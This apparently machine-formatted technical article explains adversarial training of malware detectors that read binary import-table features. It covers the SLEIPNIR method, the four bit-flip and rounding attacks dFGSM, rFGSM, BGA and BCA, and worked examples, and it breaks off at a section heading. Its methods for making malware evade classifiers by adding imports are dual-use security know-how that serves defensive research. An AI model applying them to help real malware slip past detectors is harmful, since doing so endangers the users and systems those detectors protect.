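# Bit-flip attacks inside the adversarial training of binary-feature malware detectors

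## The training problem: malware as bits that can only be added

A machine-learning malware detector takes a description of a program and classifies the program as malicious or benign. Its developers train it on thousands of labelled files, and it can then flag malware that no analyst has yet written a rule for. However, an attacker who knows the detector can often make small changes to a malicious program that preserve its behaviour but change its classification to benign. Researchers call the altered program an adversarial example. A common defence is adversarial training, in which the developers generate such examples during training and train the detector to classify them correctly.

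Much of the work on adversarial training concerns images, where an attacker can shift every pixel by an imperceptible amount. Many malware detectors instead take a long list of yes/no features, which can't be changed by a small amount. In *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware*, Al-Dujaili, Huang and colleagues (2018) developed four ways to adapt adversarial training to such features: two take small steps like those used on images and round the result, and two flip features directly. All four are inner maximizers for the same training problem. They look for the altered version of a malware sample on which the current detector does worst.

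### Programs as lists of bits

Windows programs use the Portable Executable (PE) file format. A PE file normally contains an import table, which lists the functions the program uses from Windows libraries, such as the one that opens a file or the one that starts a network connection. Software can read this table without running the program. Al-Dujaili and colleagues found 22,761 distinct functions in their collection of PE files and gave each one a fixed position in a list. They represent each program by an indicator vector $x = [x_1, \ldots, x_m]$ with $m = 22{,}761$, where $x_j = 1$ if the program imports function $j$ and $x_j = 0$ if it does not. This vector is a corner of a 22,761-dimensional cube, and the points between corners, with entries such as 0.3, do not correspond to any program.

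An attacker who changes the vector has to keep the malware working. When Windows loads a program, it looks up every function in the import table and fills in the address at which the program can call it. Adding an unused entry normally makes no difference. Deleting an entry will probably crash the program, because the code that relied on it now calls an address that Windows never filled in. The whole method is therefore based on the rule that the attacker may turn a 0 into a 1 but never a 1 into a 0.

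Al-Dujaili and colleagues assume this addition-only rule. They work only with vectors and report no test in which they rebuilt altered files and ran them. The rule is a simplification. Adding an import can break a program, because Windows will refuse to load it if the imported function does not exist on the victim's machine. A skilled author can also remove an import safely by having the program look up the function's address while it runs. Training under the rule does not expose the detector to such removals.

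### The allowed set and its size

Write $S(x)$ for the set of all corners that the attacker can reach from malware $x$ under the rule. Formally,

$$S(x) = \{\bar{x} \in \{0,1\}^m \mid x \wedge \bar{x} = x\},$$

where $\wedge$ is the bitwise AND. The condition holds exactly when every 1 in $x$ is still a 1 in $\bar{x}$. With three features the set is small enough to write out:

$$S([1,0,0]) = \{[1,0,0],\ [1,1,0],\ [1,0,1],\ [1,1,1]\}.$$

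The first bit stays fixed and the other two are free, which gives four versions, including the original. A program at [0,1,1] has one free bit and so two versions, itself and [1,1,1]. Each zero in $x$ doubles the count, so $S(x)$ has $2^z$ members, where $z$ is the number of zeros in $x$.

Each program has too many possible versions to train on all of them, which would otherwise solve the problem. A program with 100 imports has 22,661 zeros that an attacker could flip, which gives $2^{22{,}661}$ versions, a number with 6,822 digits. Even an attacker who adds exactly three functions to that program has about 1.9 trillion combinations to choose from. Al-Dujaili and colleagues add that brute force would also be wasteful, since many versions would probe the same weak spots of the detector. Training therefore needs a way to find the damaging versions directly.

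### Gradient steps, and where they go wrong on bits

An attacker tries to increase the detector's loss, and the standard way to choose which bits to add is to use the gradient of that loss. The loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ measures how wrong a detector with parameters $\theta$ is on input $x$ with true label $y$ (1 for malware, 0 for benign). It is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the detector assigns to the true label. For a malware sample, the loss is about 0.01 if the detector assigns a 99% probability to malware, 0.69 if it assigns 50%, and 4.6 if it assigns 1%.

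Ordinary training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to $\theta$ to adjust the parameters. An attack keeps $\theta$ fixed and takes the gradient with respect to the input. Its $j$th entry, $\partial L/\partial x_j$, is the rate at which the loss changes as $x_j$ increases. Although the detector only receives 0s and 1s, the network computes with real numbers, so these derivatives exist almost everywhere. A single backward pass computes all 22,761 of them.

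On images, the simplest attack that uses this information is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)).$$

Every pixel moves by the same small amount $\varepsilon$, up if its derivative is positive and down if it is negative. Only the sign of the derivative is used because no pixel may shift by more than $\varepsilon$. Close to $x$, the loss changes by roughly the sum of each pixel's shift times its derivative, and this sum is largest when every pixel shifts by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction that increases the loss.

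That straight-line estimate gets worse with distance. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, therefore took many smaller steps, recomputing the gradient each time and bringing any pixel that had changed too much back within a set limit. On handwritten digits they used 40 steps of 0.01 with a limit of 0.3 per pixel. On CIFAR10, a standard set of small colour photographs, a network that they trained on one-step examples labelled 95.1% of images correctly under a one-step attack and 0.0% under a seven-step attack. When they trained the same network on seven-step examples instead, it labelled 50.0% correctly under the seven-step attack. Training against a weak attack can therefore produce a model that looks robust but has no resistance to a stronger one.

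If the derivative is positive for the second feature and negative for the other two, a gradient-sign step of size 0.02 that keeps entries between 0 and 1 changes the program [1,0,0] to [0.98, 0.02, 0]. In a picture, changing a pixel from 0.50 to 0.52 makes it slightly brighter. In an import list, 0.02 and 0.98 are meaningless, because a program either imports a function or does not. The change to 0.98 also moves towards removing an import, which the rule forbids. Rounding every entry to the nearest whole number gives [1,0,0] again, so the step has no effect.

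Huang, Al-Dujaili and colleagues (2018), in *On Visual Hallmarks of Robustness to Adversarial Malware*, explain that they round because their detector accepts only binary inputs. But a high loss at a fractional point does not guarantee a high loss at the binary point it rounds to. Flipping bits directly avoids fractional points but has a related problem. The derivative at a binary point describes the effect of an infinitesimal change, while a flip changes a bit by a full unit, and the loss can curve considerably over that distance.

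### The min-max objective

With $S(x)$ and $L$ in hand, the goal of training fits in one line:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\bar{x} \in S(x)} L(\theta, \bar{x}, y)\right].$$

The inner maximum selects, for each malware sample, the reachable version with the highest loss. The outer minimum selects the parameters that minimize the average of those losses. Mądry and colleagues made this form standard for neural networks, though they trace the idea to Abraham Wald's work in statistics in the 1930s and 1940s. The form is appealing because it provides a guarantee. If the worst-case loss for a malware sample stays below 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), the detector gives every version in $S(x)$ more than a 50% probability of being malicious, so no sequence of additions can get that sample past the detector.

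The guarantee holds only if the search finds the version of the sample with the highest loss. A search that stops at a version with a lower loss underestimates the worst-case loss, and the sample may look safe when it is not. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, therefore treats adversarial training as an approximation to the worst-case risk that depends on the strength of the attack used in training.

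### What Danskin's theorem covers

The outer minimization needs a gradient too, and here there is an apparent obstacle. The quantity to reduce is $\phi(\theta) = \max_{\bar{x} \in S(x)} L(\theta, \bar{x}, 1)$, and the worst version $\bar{x}$ itself depends on $\theta$. It might seem that training has to account for how the search would respond to each change of parameters. A result from optimization theory, Danskin's theorem, removes the need. As Mądry and colleagues state it, the theorem requires a compact set of alternatives and a loss whose gradient in $\theta$ is continuous. $S(x)$ is finite, so it meets the first condition automatically. If exactly one version $x^*$ attains the maximum, then

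$$\nabla \phi(\theta) = \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x^*, 1).$$

Each update finds the version with the highest loss, holds it fixed and takes an ordinary training step on it. For a finite set, this works because if the loss at $x^*$ exceeds the loss at every other version by some margin, it remains the highest after a small enough change in $\theta$. The worst-case loss near $\theta$ is therefore the loss at $x^*$. This is especially convenient for bits because it avoids differentiating through a search made of flips and rounding.

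When several versions tie for the highest loss, the theorem gives only a directional derivative. Along any direction $h$, the worst-case loss changes at the largest of the rates $h^\top \nabla_\theta L$ among the tied versions. Mądry and colleagues concluded from the theorem that stepping against the gradient for any one of these versions still lowers the worst-case loss, and Al-Dujaili and colleagues rely on this conclusion. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) reported a counterexample in which the step raises the worst-case loss whatever the learning rate.

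For example, suppose a detector has two parameters, and two versions, $a$ and $b$, tie for the highest loss, with gradients (1, 0) and (−1, 1). A small step in the direction (−1, 0), against the gradient of $a$, lowers the loss on $a$ but raises the loss on $b$ by the same amount, so the maximum goes up. A small step in the direction (−1, −2) would have lowered both. The original proof shows that the worst-case loss rises along the gradient of a maximizer. Its next step, that the loss therefore falls in the opposite direction, holds for a smooth function but can fail at a tie. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) attributes the problem to relying on a single adversarial example per sample. Some later theory, such as *On the Escaping Efficiency of Distributed Adversarial Training Algorithms* (2025), assumes that the maximizer is unique.

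It is unclear how much this matters for malware. Exact ties may be rare, but $S(x)$ has so many corners that the second-highest loss could easily be just below the highest, and an ordinary-sized training step could reverse their order. On images, Latorre and colleagues found that an update direction that accounted for ties improved robustness faster early in training. They also found that the standard method still did better on networks with ReLU units and batch normalization, two common components, which current theory could not explain.

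An approximate maximizer raises a more serious difficulty, since with $2^{22{,}661}$ candidates a search has no practical way to confirm that it has found the best one. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes that Danskin's theorem "does not strictly apply" in that situation. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, give a one-line example of what can go wrong:

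$$\min_\theta\ \max_{-1 \le x' \le 1}\ \max(\theta x', 0)^2, \quad \text{starting at } \theta = 1.$$

The worst input is $x' = 1$, where the loss is 1 and its gradient in $\theta$ is 2, so training would correctly reduce $\theta$. But the slope with respect to $x'$ is zero at $x' = 0$, and a gradient search that lands there stays there. The loss and its gradient in $\theta$ are both 0 at that point, so training stops without fixing the weakness. A milder failure occurs in the malware setting when a search finds nothing worse than the original program. The search returns $x$ itself, and the detector gets an ordinary training step on unaltered malware.

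Mądry and colleagues knew that their maximizers were approximate and that their ReLU networks lacked the continuous gradients that the theorem requires. They dismissed the discontinuities because they occur only on a set of measure zero. They defended the approximate maximizers by arguing that a local maximum is the true maximum over some smaller set $S' \subset S$, so training on it makes progress against an attacker confined to $S'$. With bits, $S'$ could be just the few corners that the search visited. Robustness over those corners is much weaker than robustness over $S(x)$, and the tie problem applies within $S'$ too.

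Their better argument came from experiments in which they restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly with no extreme outliers, which suggests that on images one good local maximum is about as bad for the model as another. They also saw the loss on adversarial examples fall steadily during training. Al-Dujaili and colleagues took these image experiments as encouragement for binary features but left the study of that loss landscape to future work, so the case for training on approximate maximizers in $S(x)$ has to rest on how the resulting detectors perform.

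### The SLEIPNIR loop

Al-Dujaili and colleagues call their training procedure SLEIPNIR, after the horse in Norse myth, a pun on the "saddle point" sought in a min-max problem. The seven-line algorithm takes as inputs a neural network $N$, a training set $D$, a minibatch size $s$, the number $r$ of malware samples in each minibatch and an inner maximizer $A$.

1. Set the parameters of $N$ to random values.
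2. Start a loop over lines 3 to 6.
3. Read a minibatch $B$ of $s$ programs from $D$, with the $r$ malware samples first and the $s - r$ benign programs after them.
4. For each malware sample $x$, run $A$ to find an altered version $x_{\text{adv}}$ in $S(x)$. The search uses $N$ as it stands at this moment, so the same sample can get a different altered version each time it comes round.
5. Build a new minibatch $B'$ from the $r$ altered versions and the $s - r$ benign programs. The altered versions replace the originals; they do not join them.
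6. Take one training step on $B'$. The altered versions stay fixed during the step, which is where the argument from Danskin's theorem comes in.
7. Go back to line 3 unless training has converged.

In the 2018 experiment $s$ was 16. The paper gives no value for $r$, but the data held equal numbers of malicious and benign files, so about half of each minibatch was presumably malware. The loss that line 6 reduces is

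$$\frac{1}{s}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{r} \max_{\bar{x}^{(i)} \in S(x^{(i)})} L(\theta, \bar{x}^{(i)}, 1) + \sum_{i=r+1}^{s} L(\theta, x^{(i)}, 0)\right],$$

with whatever $A$ finds standing in for the true maximum.

Only the first sum contains a search, because only malware authors have a reason to fool the detector. The developer of a benign program gains nothing from having it flagged as malicious. Al-Dujaili and colleagues mention one exception, an attacker who crafts misleading benign programs to corrupt the training data, but leave it for later work.

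The two sums can also conflict. If a benign program imports everything that a malware sample imports, plus more, its vector lies inside that sample's allowed set. The first sum then requires the label "malicious" for that vector and the second requires "benign", so no choice of parameters can satisfy both. Malware with a very short import list is the most likely to cause this conflict, since more benign programs will contain its whole list.

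## Rounding gradient-sign steps: dFGSM and rFGSM

dFGSM and rFGSM adapt the image methods to indicator vectors in the simplest way, by ignoring the binary constraint during the search and restoring it at the end. Both take many small gradient-sign steps from the malware sample through fractional points, then round the final point to a corner of $S(x)$. They differ only in the rounding. dFGSM (d for deterministic) compares every entry with the same fixed threshold, while rFGSM (r for randomized) draws a new random threshold for each feature.

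Al-Dujaili and colleagues took the idea of rounding from linear programming. Problems with yes/no decisions are often hard to solve directly, so a solver first makes the problem much easier by allowing fractional decisions, then rounds the answer. The researchers also cite MalGAN as a precedent in malware research. This 2017 system generates evasive malware vectors without access to the detector's parameters and rounds at a fixed threshold of 0.5.

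### The two algorithms

Both procedures take a malware sample $x$, the current detector with parameters $\theta$, a number of steps $k$ and a step size $\varepsilon$.

1. Set $x^0 = x$. Any other corner of $S(x)$ would also be a valid start, but the 2018 experiments always began at the sample itself.
2. Repeat $k$ times: compute the gradient of the loss at the current point, move every entry by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its derivative's sign, and clip the result to the range from 0 to 1:

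$$x_j^{t+1} = \min\left(1, \max\left(0,\ x_j^t + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\frac{\partial L(\theta, x^t, 1)}{\partial x_j^t}\right)\right)\right).$$

3. Round the final point. dFGSM sets entry $j$ to 1 if $x_j^k > \alpha$ and to 0 otherwise, with one $\alpha$ for all features. rFGSM sets it to 1 if $x_j^k > \alpha_j$, where each $\alpha_j$ is a separate draw from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1.
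4. Take the bitwise OR of the rounded vector with $x$. This restores any original import that the steps removed and guarantees that the result lies in $S(x)$.
5. Compute the loss of the resulting vector $\bar{x}$ and the loss of $x$, and return whichever vector has the higher loss.

rFGSM compares each entry with a uniform random threshold, so it sets a feature whose entry is 0.7 with probability 0.7. dFGSM with $\alpha = 0.5$ always sets that feature.

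The code that Al-Dujaili and colleagues released, ALFA-group's *robust-adv-malware-detection* (2018), follows these steps closely. It rounds once, after the last gradient step, with a default $\alpha$ of 0.5 for dFGSM. For rFGSM, it draws a new threshold for every feature of every sample each time it runs the search. In step 5, it returns to $x$ only if the rounded vector has a strictly lower loss than $x$, so it keeps the rounded vector in a tie.

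Step 5 ensures that the search never returns a version on which the detector does better than on the original. However, it compares only two candidates, the original and the single new corner that the 50 gradient steps lead to. If the detector does better on that corner, the search can only return the original.

### What 50 steps of 0.02 imply

Al-Dujaili and colleagues chose $k = 50$ and $\varepsilon = 0.02$ so that the steps would be small enough to follow the gradient accurately and numerous enough to get close to other corners, since rounding would otherwise cancel the changes. Several consequences follow from the formulas, although the 2018 paper does not state them.

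The total distance that an entry can travel is $50 \times 0.02 = 1$, exactly the distance from 0 to 1. If the derivative for an absent feature is positive at all 50 steps, its entry therefore ends at 1. That is above 0.5 and above any random threshold, so both methods add the feature. If the derivative is never positive, the entry stays at 0 and neither method adds the feature. The choice of rounding can thus affect only the features whose derivative was positive at some of the 50 steps but not at all of them. Some examples:

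| Derivative over the 50 steps | Final entry | dFGSM ($\alpha = 0.5$) | rFGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive throughout | 1 | adds the feature | adds it always |
| Negative or zero throughout | 0 | does not add it | adds it never |
| Positive for 40, then negative for 10 | 0.6 | adds the feature | adds it in 60% of draws |
| Positive for 30, then negative for 20 | 0.2 | does not add it | adds it in 20% of draws |
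| Negative for 20, then positive for 30 | 0.6 | adds the feature | adds it in 60% of draws |

The last two rows contain the same number of positive and negative steps but end at different values. An entry at 0 can't go any lower, so negative steps have no effect at the start but undo earlier positive steps at the end.

How often the derivative changes sign depends on the detector. If the detector's score is a weighted sum of the features, as in logistic regression, the sign never changes. Both methods then add every absent feature whose weight pushes the score toward benign. This produces the version with the highest loss in $S(x)$, so rounding does no harm. In a network with ReLU units, a derivative can change sign when a hidden unit switches on or off, and it is zero when no active unit connects the feature to the output. Al-Dujaili and colleagues do not report how many of the 22,761 features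 had derivatives that changed sign or vanished in their detectors.

The total travel, $k\varepsilon$, matters more than either number alone. The search functions in ALFA-group's code default to 25 steps, but the accompanying settings file changes this to 50. Calling dFGSM directly with the default gives a total travel of 0.5. In exact arithmetic, no entry can then exceed the 0.5 threshold, so the search always returns the original program. With the same setting, rFGSM adds each steadily rising feature with probability one half.

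Neither method limits the number of features it adds. The gradient-sign step ignores the size of the derivative, so it raises a feature that barely affects the loss as fast as the most damaging one. In the earlier example, a program with 100 imports leaves 22,661 features to add. If half of these have a positive derivative throughout, both methods return a version with more than 11,000 extra imports. The training problem permits this because $S(x)$ puts no limit on additions, but the resulting vector is very different from one produced by an attacker who adds ten imports.

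Clipping keeps every entry between 0 and 1, but it lets the entries for imports the malware already has fall below 1. If an import makes the program look malicious, the loss rises as its entry falls, so the steps push the entry down, and after 50 such steps it reaches 0. The OR restores it at the end. Until then, the search computes gradients for a program that is gradually losing its most suspicious imports, and in a nonlinear network these gradients may differ from those for the real program. Clipping each entry to the range from $x_j$ to 1 would avoid this, but neither the published formulas nor the code does so.

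### A detector on which the two methods differ

A detector with four features is small enough to follow by hand. Its score is

$$s = -0.2 + 1.2x_1 - 1.5x_2 - 1.0x_3 - 0.5x_4 + 4\max(0,\ x_2 + x_3 + x_4 - 1.5),$$

and it labels a program malicious if $s$ is at least 0. For malware the loss is $\log(1 + e^{-s})$, so a lower score means a higher loss. The first feature is an import typical of malware. The other three are typical of benign programs, and each of them alone lowers the score. The last term acts like a hidden ReLU unit that responds to padding: once a program has two or more of the benign-looking imports, the score goes up again.

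The malware sample is $x = (1,0,0,0)$, with a score of 1.0. Its allowed set has eight corners:

| Features added | Corner | Score $s$ | Loss | Label | Chance that rFGSM draws it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (1,0,0,0) | 1.0 | 0.313 | malicious | 11.1% |
| $x_2$ | (1,1,0,0) | −0.5 | 0.974 | benign | 12.0% |
| $x_3$ | (1,0,1,0) | 0.0 | 0.693 | malicious | 12.0% |
| $x_4$ | (1,0,0,1) | 0.5 | 0.474 | malicious | 12.0% |
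| $x_2, x_3$ | (1,1,1,0) | 0.5 | 0.474 | malicious | 13.0% |
| $x_2, x_4$ | (1,1,0,1) | 1.0 | 0.313 | malicious | 13.0% |
| $x_3, x_4$ | (1,0,1,1) | 1.5 | 0.201 | malicious | 13.0% |
| $x_2, x_3, x_4$ | (1,1,1,1) | 4.0 | 0.018 | malicious | 14.1% |

Only one corner evades the detector, and it is one bit flip away from $x$. BGA and BCA, the two methods that flip bits directly, both find it in one step.

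The gradient-sign methods follow a longer path. At the start, the loss has a positive derivative with respect to $x_2$, $x_3$ and $x_4$ and a negative one with respect to $x_1$. Each step therefore raises each of the three absent features by 0.02, even though $x_2$ has three times the weight of $x_4$, and lowers $x_1$ by the same amount.

| Step | $x_1$ | $x_2 = x_3 = x_4$ | Score $s$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
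| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.313 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.616 |
| 25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −1.10 | 1.387 |
| 26 | 0.48 | 0.52 | −0.94 | 1.273 |
| 27 | 0.46 | 0.50 | −1.15 | 1.424 |
| 50 | 0.00 | 0.52 | −1.52 | 1.718 |

After 25 steps the three entries are at 0.50 and sum to 1.5, the threshold above which the padding term is active. By the usual software convention, the term's slope at the threshold is 0, so the entries step up once more, to 0.52. The term is then active and adds 4 to each feature's derivative, which reverses the sign of all three. The entries step back to 0.50, the term switches off, and they step up again. They alternate until the search ends, and since the number of steps is even, they end at 0.52.

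The search has succeeded if judged by the loss at the fractional point, where the score is −1.52, well within the benign range. Removing $x_1$, which the rules forbid, accounts for part of this, but with $x_1$ restored to 1 the score would be −0.32, and the detector would still label the point benign.

dFGSM then rounds the three entries. All of them exceed 0.5, so it adds all three features, and the OR restores $x_1$. The result is (1,1,1,1), whose score of 4.0 is the highest in the table, making it the easiest version to detect. Its loss of 0.018 is below the original's 0.313, so dFGSM discards it and returns $x$, missing a program one flip away that evades the detector.

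Floating-point errors can change the entries' final values but not dFGSM's output. If the sum comes out slightly above 1.5 at step 25, the entries reverse direction one step earlier and end near 0.48. dFGSM then rounds all three down to 0 and again returns $x$.

rFGSM starts from the same final point but treats 0.52 as a probability. It adds each of the three features independently with a 52% chance, which gives the percentages in the table of corners. It draws the worst corner with probability $0.52 \times 0.48 \times 0.48$, or about 12%. In about 49% of draws it gets one of the four corners with a higher loss than $x$. In the remaining draws it gains nothing: it draws $x$ itself, a corner that ties with $x$, or a corner with a lower loss, which step 5 rejects. The loss of the version that it returns averages 0.478, compared with 0.313 for dFGSM and 0.974 for a perfect search.

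If the score were a weighted sum of the features, its average over many random roundings would equal the score at the fractional point, so a promising fractional point would lead to promising corners on average. This equality fails with the padding term, where the fractional point scores −0.32 (with $x_1$ restored) but the corners drawn from it average 1.06. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, call both kinds of rounding naive and propose a prioritized rounding instead.

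### Why random draws help over many epochs

A 12% chance of finding the worst corner would be poor for a single attack, but training repeats the search on each malware sample once per epoch, and Al-Dujaili and colleagues trained for 150 epochs. If the four-feature detector stayed fixed, rFGSM would have a 72% chance of drawing the worst corner at least once in 10 epochs and a 92% chance in 20. dFGSM has no randomness, so it would return $x$ in every epoch, and only a change in the detector could produce a different result.

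The detector changes during training, so dFGSM doesn't stay stuck forever. But the version that the search returns determines which parameters the next training step can correct. Features 2 to 4 are all 0 at $x$, so the gradient with respect to their weights is also 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, an ordinary gradient step on $x$ raises the constant term and the weight of $x_1$ by 0.027 each. This raises the score of every corner in $S(x)$ by 0.054, including the one that evades, but leaves the weight of −1.5 on $x_2$ unchanged. The same step on (1,1,0,0) raises the constant and the weights of both $x_1$ and $x_2$ by 0.062 each. This raises the evading corner's score by 0.187, more than three times as much, and corrects the weight that caused the problem. Raising the constant and the weight of $x_1$ also makes benign programs more likely to trigger a false alarm.

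The example favors rFGSM because only three features are undecided. With 30 features near 0.5, the chance of drawing any particular combination is about one in a billion, so it is very unlikely to come up in 150 epochs. On a real import list, random thresholds therefore have to help by spreading training over many different corners. A network that learns to label these correctly may also do better on similar corners it never saw. dFGSM tends to treat undecided features as a block, adding all those that end just above the threshold and none of those that end just below it.

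Drawing several sets of thresholds from the same final point and keeping the version with the highest loss would improve the search with little extra computation. Neither the published method nor the released code does this. In the four-feature example, ten draws would find the worst corner 72% of the time within a single search. Each extra draw needs one forward pass through the network, whereas each of the 50 gradient steps needs a forward and a backward pass.

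Al-Dujaili and colleagues tried to measure variety by counting the distinct malware vectors each method produced during training. They report a coverage ratio of 4.0 for rFGSM and 2.6 for dFGSM, against 1.0 for natural training. The ordering fits the argument, but the released code casts doubt on the numbers. The code compares vectors by their printed text, which it generates with the NumPy library. By default, NumPy shortens the printout of any array of more than 1,000 entries to the first three and the last three. If the published figures came from this code with default settings, the count distinguished vectors by only 6 of their 22,761 features and could not have exceeded 64.

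### When rounding cancels every change

Rounding can also cancel the search's progress entirely. Huang and colleagues plotted the loss on a single malware sample after each step of rFGSM. The loss reached a high value on a naturally trained detector. It rose much less on a detector trained with rFGSM, and at the last iteration the changes went back to 0. They explain that the increase was too small to pass the rounding threshold.

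Judging by the formulas, this explanation may be incomplete. Random thresholds cancel every change only if each entry that moved falls below its own threshold. That is likely if only a few entries moved, or if they all stayed very close to 0. But if 1,000 features each ended at 0.02, the chance that rFGSM would add none of them is about two in a billion. When many features have moved, it is more plausible that rounding added some, that the resulting corner had a lower loss than the original, and that the final comparison returned $x$, as happened with dFGSM on the four-feature detector.

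In either case, the search returns $x$ and the detector trains on unaltered malware. This is harmless if the detector has become so robust that no version in $S(x)$ has a higher loss than $x$. But the search also returns $x$ when such versions exist and rounding keeps missing them, and the result looks the same. Someone who judged the four-feature detector by its loss under dFGSM would wrongly conclude that adding features could not raise its loss.

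## Flipping bits directly: BGA and BCA

BGA (bit gradient ascent) and BCA (bit coordinate ascent) avoid rounding by moving only between binary feature vectors. At each step they use the gradient at the current vector to choose which bits to flip, then measure the loss at the new vector. In 50 steps they can test up to 50 new versions of the malware and return the one with the highest loss, while a gradient-sign search of the same length tests only one.

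### The two algorithms

Both procedures take a malware sample $x$, the current detector and a number of steps $k$, which Al-Dujaili and colleagues set to 50. They need no step size, because a flip changes a bit by 1.

1. Start at $x^0 = x$ and record $x$ as the best corner so far.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current corner $x^t$ and multiply each entry by a sign factor:

$$a_j = (1 - 2x_j^t)\,\frac{\partial L(\theta, x^t, 1)}{\partial x_j^t}.$$

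3. Choose the bits to flip. BGA chooses every bit for which

$$a_j \ge \frac{1}{\sqrt{m}}\,\lVert \nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, 1) \rVert_2.$$

BCA chooses only the bit with the largest $a_j$.

4. Flip the chosen bits.
5. Take the bitwise OR of the result with $x$, which restores any original import that step 4 removed. This gives the next corner, $x^{t+1}$.
6. Compute the loss at $x^{t+1}$. If it is higher than the loss at the best corner so far, record $x^{t+1}$ as the best.
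7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 until $k$ steps are complete, then return the best corner.

The sign factor $1 - 2x_j$ is the change in $x_j$ when bit $j$ is flipped, which is 1 if the bit is 0 and −1 if it is 1. Multiplying this change by the derivative of the loss with respect to $x_j$ gives $a_j$, a linear estimate of how much the loss would rise if the search flipped only that bit.

Both searches can remove features they added earlier, because the OR protects only the imports that the malware had at the start. A feature that raised the loss when the search added it may lower the loss once other features are present, and a later step can then set it back to 0.

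The next corner depends only on the current one, so a search that fails to leave a corner stays there for its remaining steps, and a search that returns to an earlier corner repeats the same loop. ALFA-group's code can vary the path by starting from a random corner, with each absent feature added with probability one half, but this option is off during training. The code also counts the starting corner as the first of its $k$ iterations, so setting $k$ to 50 gives 49 rounds of flips.

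### What BGA's threshold measures

Write $g$ for the gradient. BGA's threshold is its length divided by $\sqrt{m}$, which is the same as

$$\frac{\lVert g \rVert_2}{\sqrt{m}} = \sqrt{\frac{g_1^2 + g_2^2 + \cdots + g_m^2}{m}}.$$

This is the root mean square of the entries, a kind of average size that ignores their signs. A bit passes if flipping it should raise the loss and the loss's derivative with respect to that bit is at least this large in magnitude. Al-Dujaili and colleagues derive the threshold geometrically. If all $m$ entries of a vector of length 1 were equal in size, each would have magnitude $1/\sqrt{m}$, so a bit that passes contributes at least an equal share to the gradient's length.

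The number of flips therefore depends on how the gradient is distributed. If one feature dominates, BGA may flip only that feature. If all absent features have equally large positive derivatives, it adds all of them in one step. Real gradients will fall between these extremes. As a rough guide, if the gradient's entries followed a bell curve centred on zero, about 16% of them would exceed the threshold. For a program with 100 imports, BGA would then add about 3,600 features in the first step.

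At least one gradient entry is always as large in absolute value as the root mean square, but its sign may be wrong, in which case BGA may flip no bits. If the gradient is exactly zero, the threshold is also zero, so every bit satisfies $0 \ge 0$ and BGA adds every missing import at once.

### Both searches on the four-feature detector

On the four-feature detector that defeated dFGSM, both searches go straight from the malware sample, (1,0,0,0), to the one version that evades, (1,1,0,0).

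The loss depends on the features only through the score $s$, so each derivative of the loss is the corresponding derivative of the score multiplied by a common factor, which is −0.269 at this corner. BGA and BCA only compare entries of the same gradient, so the size of the factor has no effect on their choices. Without it, the values of $a_j$ can be read straight from the weights of the detector:

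| Feature | Current bit | Slope of the score | $a_j$ | BGA | BCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | flips it, and the OR restores it | leaves it |
| $x_2$ | 0 | −1.5 | 1.5 | flips it | flips it |
| $x_3$ | 0 | −1.0 | 1.0 | leaves it | leaves it |
| $x_4$ | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | leaves it | leaves it |

In the same units, BGA's threshold is $\sqrt{(1.2^2 + 1.5^2 + 1.0^2 + 0.5^2)/4} \approx 1.11$. Only $x_1$ and $x_2$ exceed it. Flipping them gives (0,1,0,0), and the OR with the original turns that into (1,1,0,0), so BGA reaches the worst corner in one step. BCA also reaches it, because $x_2$ has the largest gradient entry.

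At (1,1,0,0) the bit $x_2$ is now 1, so its entry changes sign to −1.5, while the other three entries and the threshold stay the same. Only $x_1$ passes BGA's threshold, and BCA also selects $x_1$ because it has the largest entry. Both searches remove $x_1$ and restore it at every remaining step, so neither moves again. This does not affect the result here, because they have already recorded the best corner.

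### The older greedy method

Adding one feature at a time predates BCA. Grosse, Papernot and colleagues (2016) used it to attack Android malware detectors in *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification*. Their detectors took 545,333 binary features as input, and the attack could add only features from an app's manifest, the file that lists its components and permissions. An extra line in that file does not interfere with the app's code.

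The method computes the derivative of the detector's benign output with respect to every feature, then adds the absent, permitted feature with the largest derivative. It repeats both steps until the detector labels the app benign, the budget runs out, or no derivative is positive. With a budget of 20 additions, the attack let 35% to 84% of previously detected malware evade detection, depending on the network. The average number of additions ranged from about 10 to 18.

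Al-Dujaili and colleagues compared their own methods with the version of this attack in Grosse, Papernot and colleagues (2017), *Adversarial examples for malware detection*. They stress that it raises the benign output and not the loss. For choosing the next feature, this makes no difference. Write $F_0$ for the probability that the detector assigns to benign and $F_1$ for the probability of malware. Since $F_0 + F_1 = 1$ and the loss is $-\log F_1$,

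$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_j} = -\frac{1}{F_1}\frac{\partial F_1}{\partial x_j} = \frac{1}{F_1}\frac{\partial F_0}{\partial x_j}.$$

The two derivatives differ by a positive factor that is the same for every feature, so they rank the absent features in the same order.

Unlike the greedy method, which considers only absent features and so cannot undo an addition, BCA ranks all features, including the original imports that it cannot remove, and can undo its additions. BCA also continues after the malware evades detection. This suits min-max training because the goal is to maximize the loss, and a version that barely evades detection may be far from the maximum. BCA always selects a bit, even if every $a_j$ is negative and the loss is likely to fall, so it can leave a local maximum and keep searching without losing the best corner it has recorded.

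On the four-feature detector, the greedy method adds $x_2$ and stops, because the program now evades.

### How BCA stalls on an import that it cannot remove

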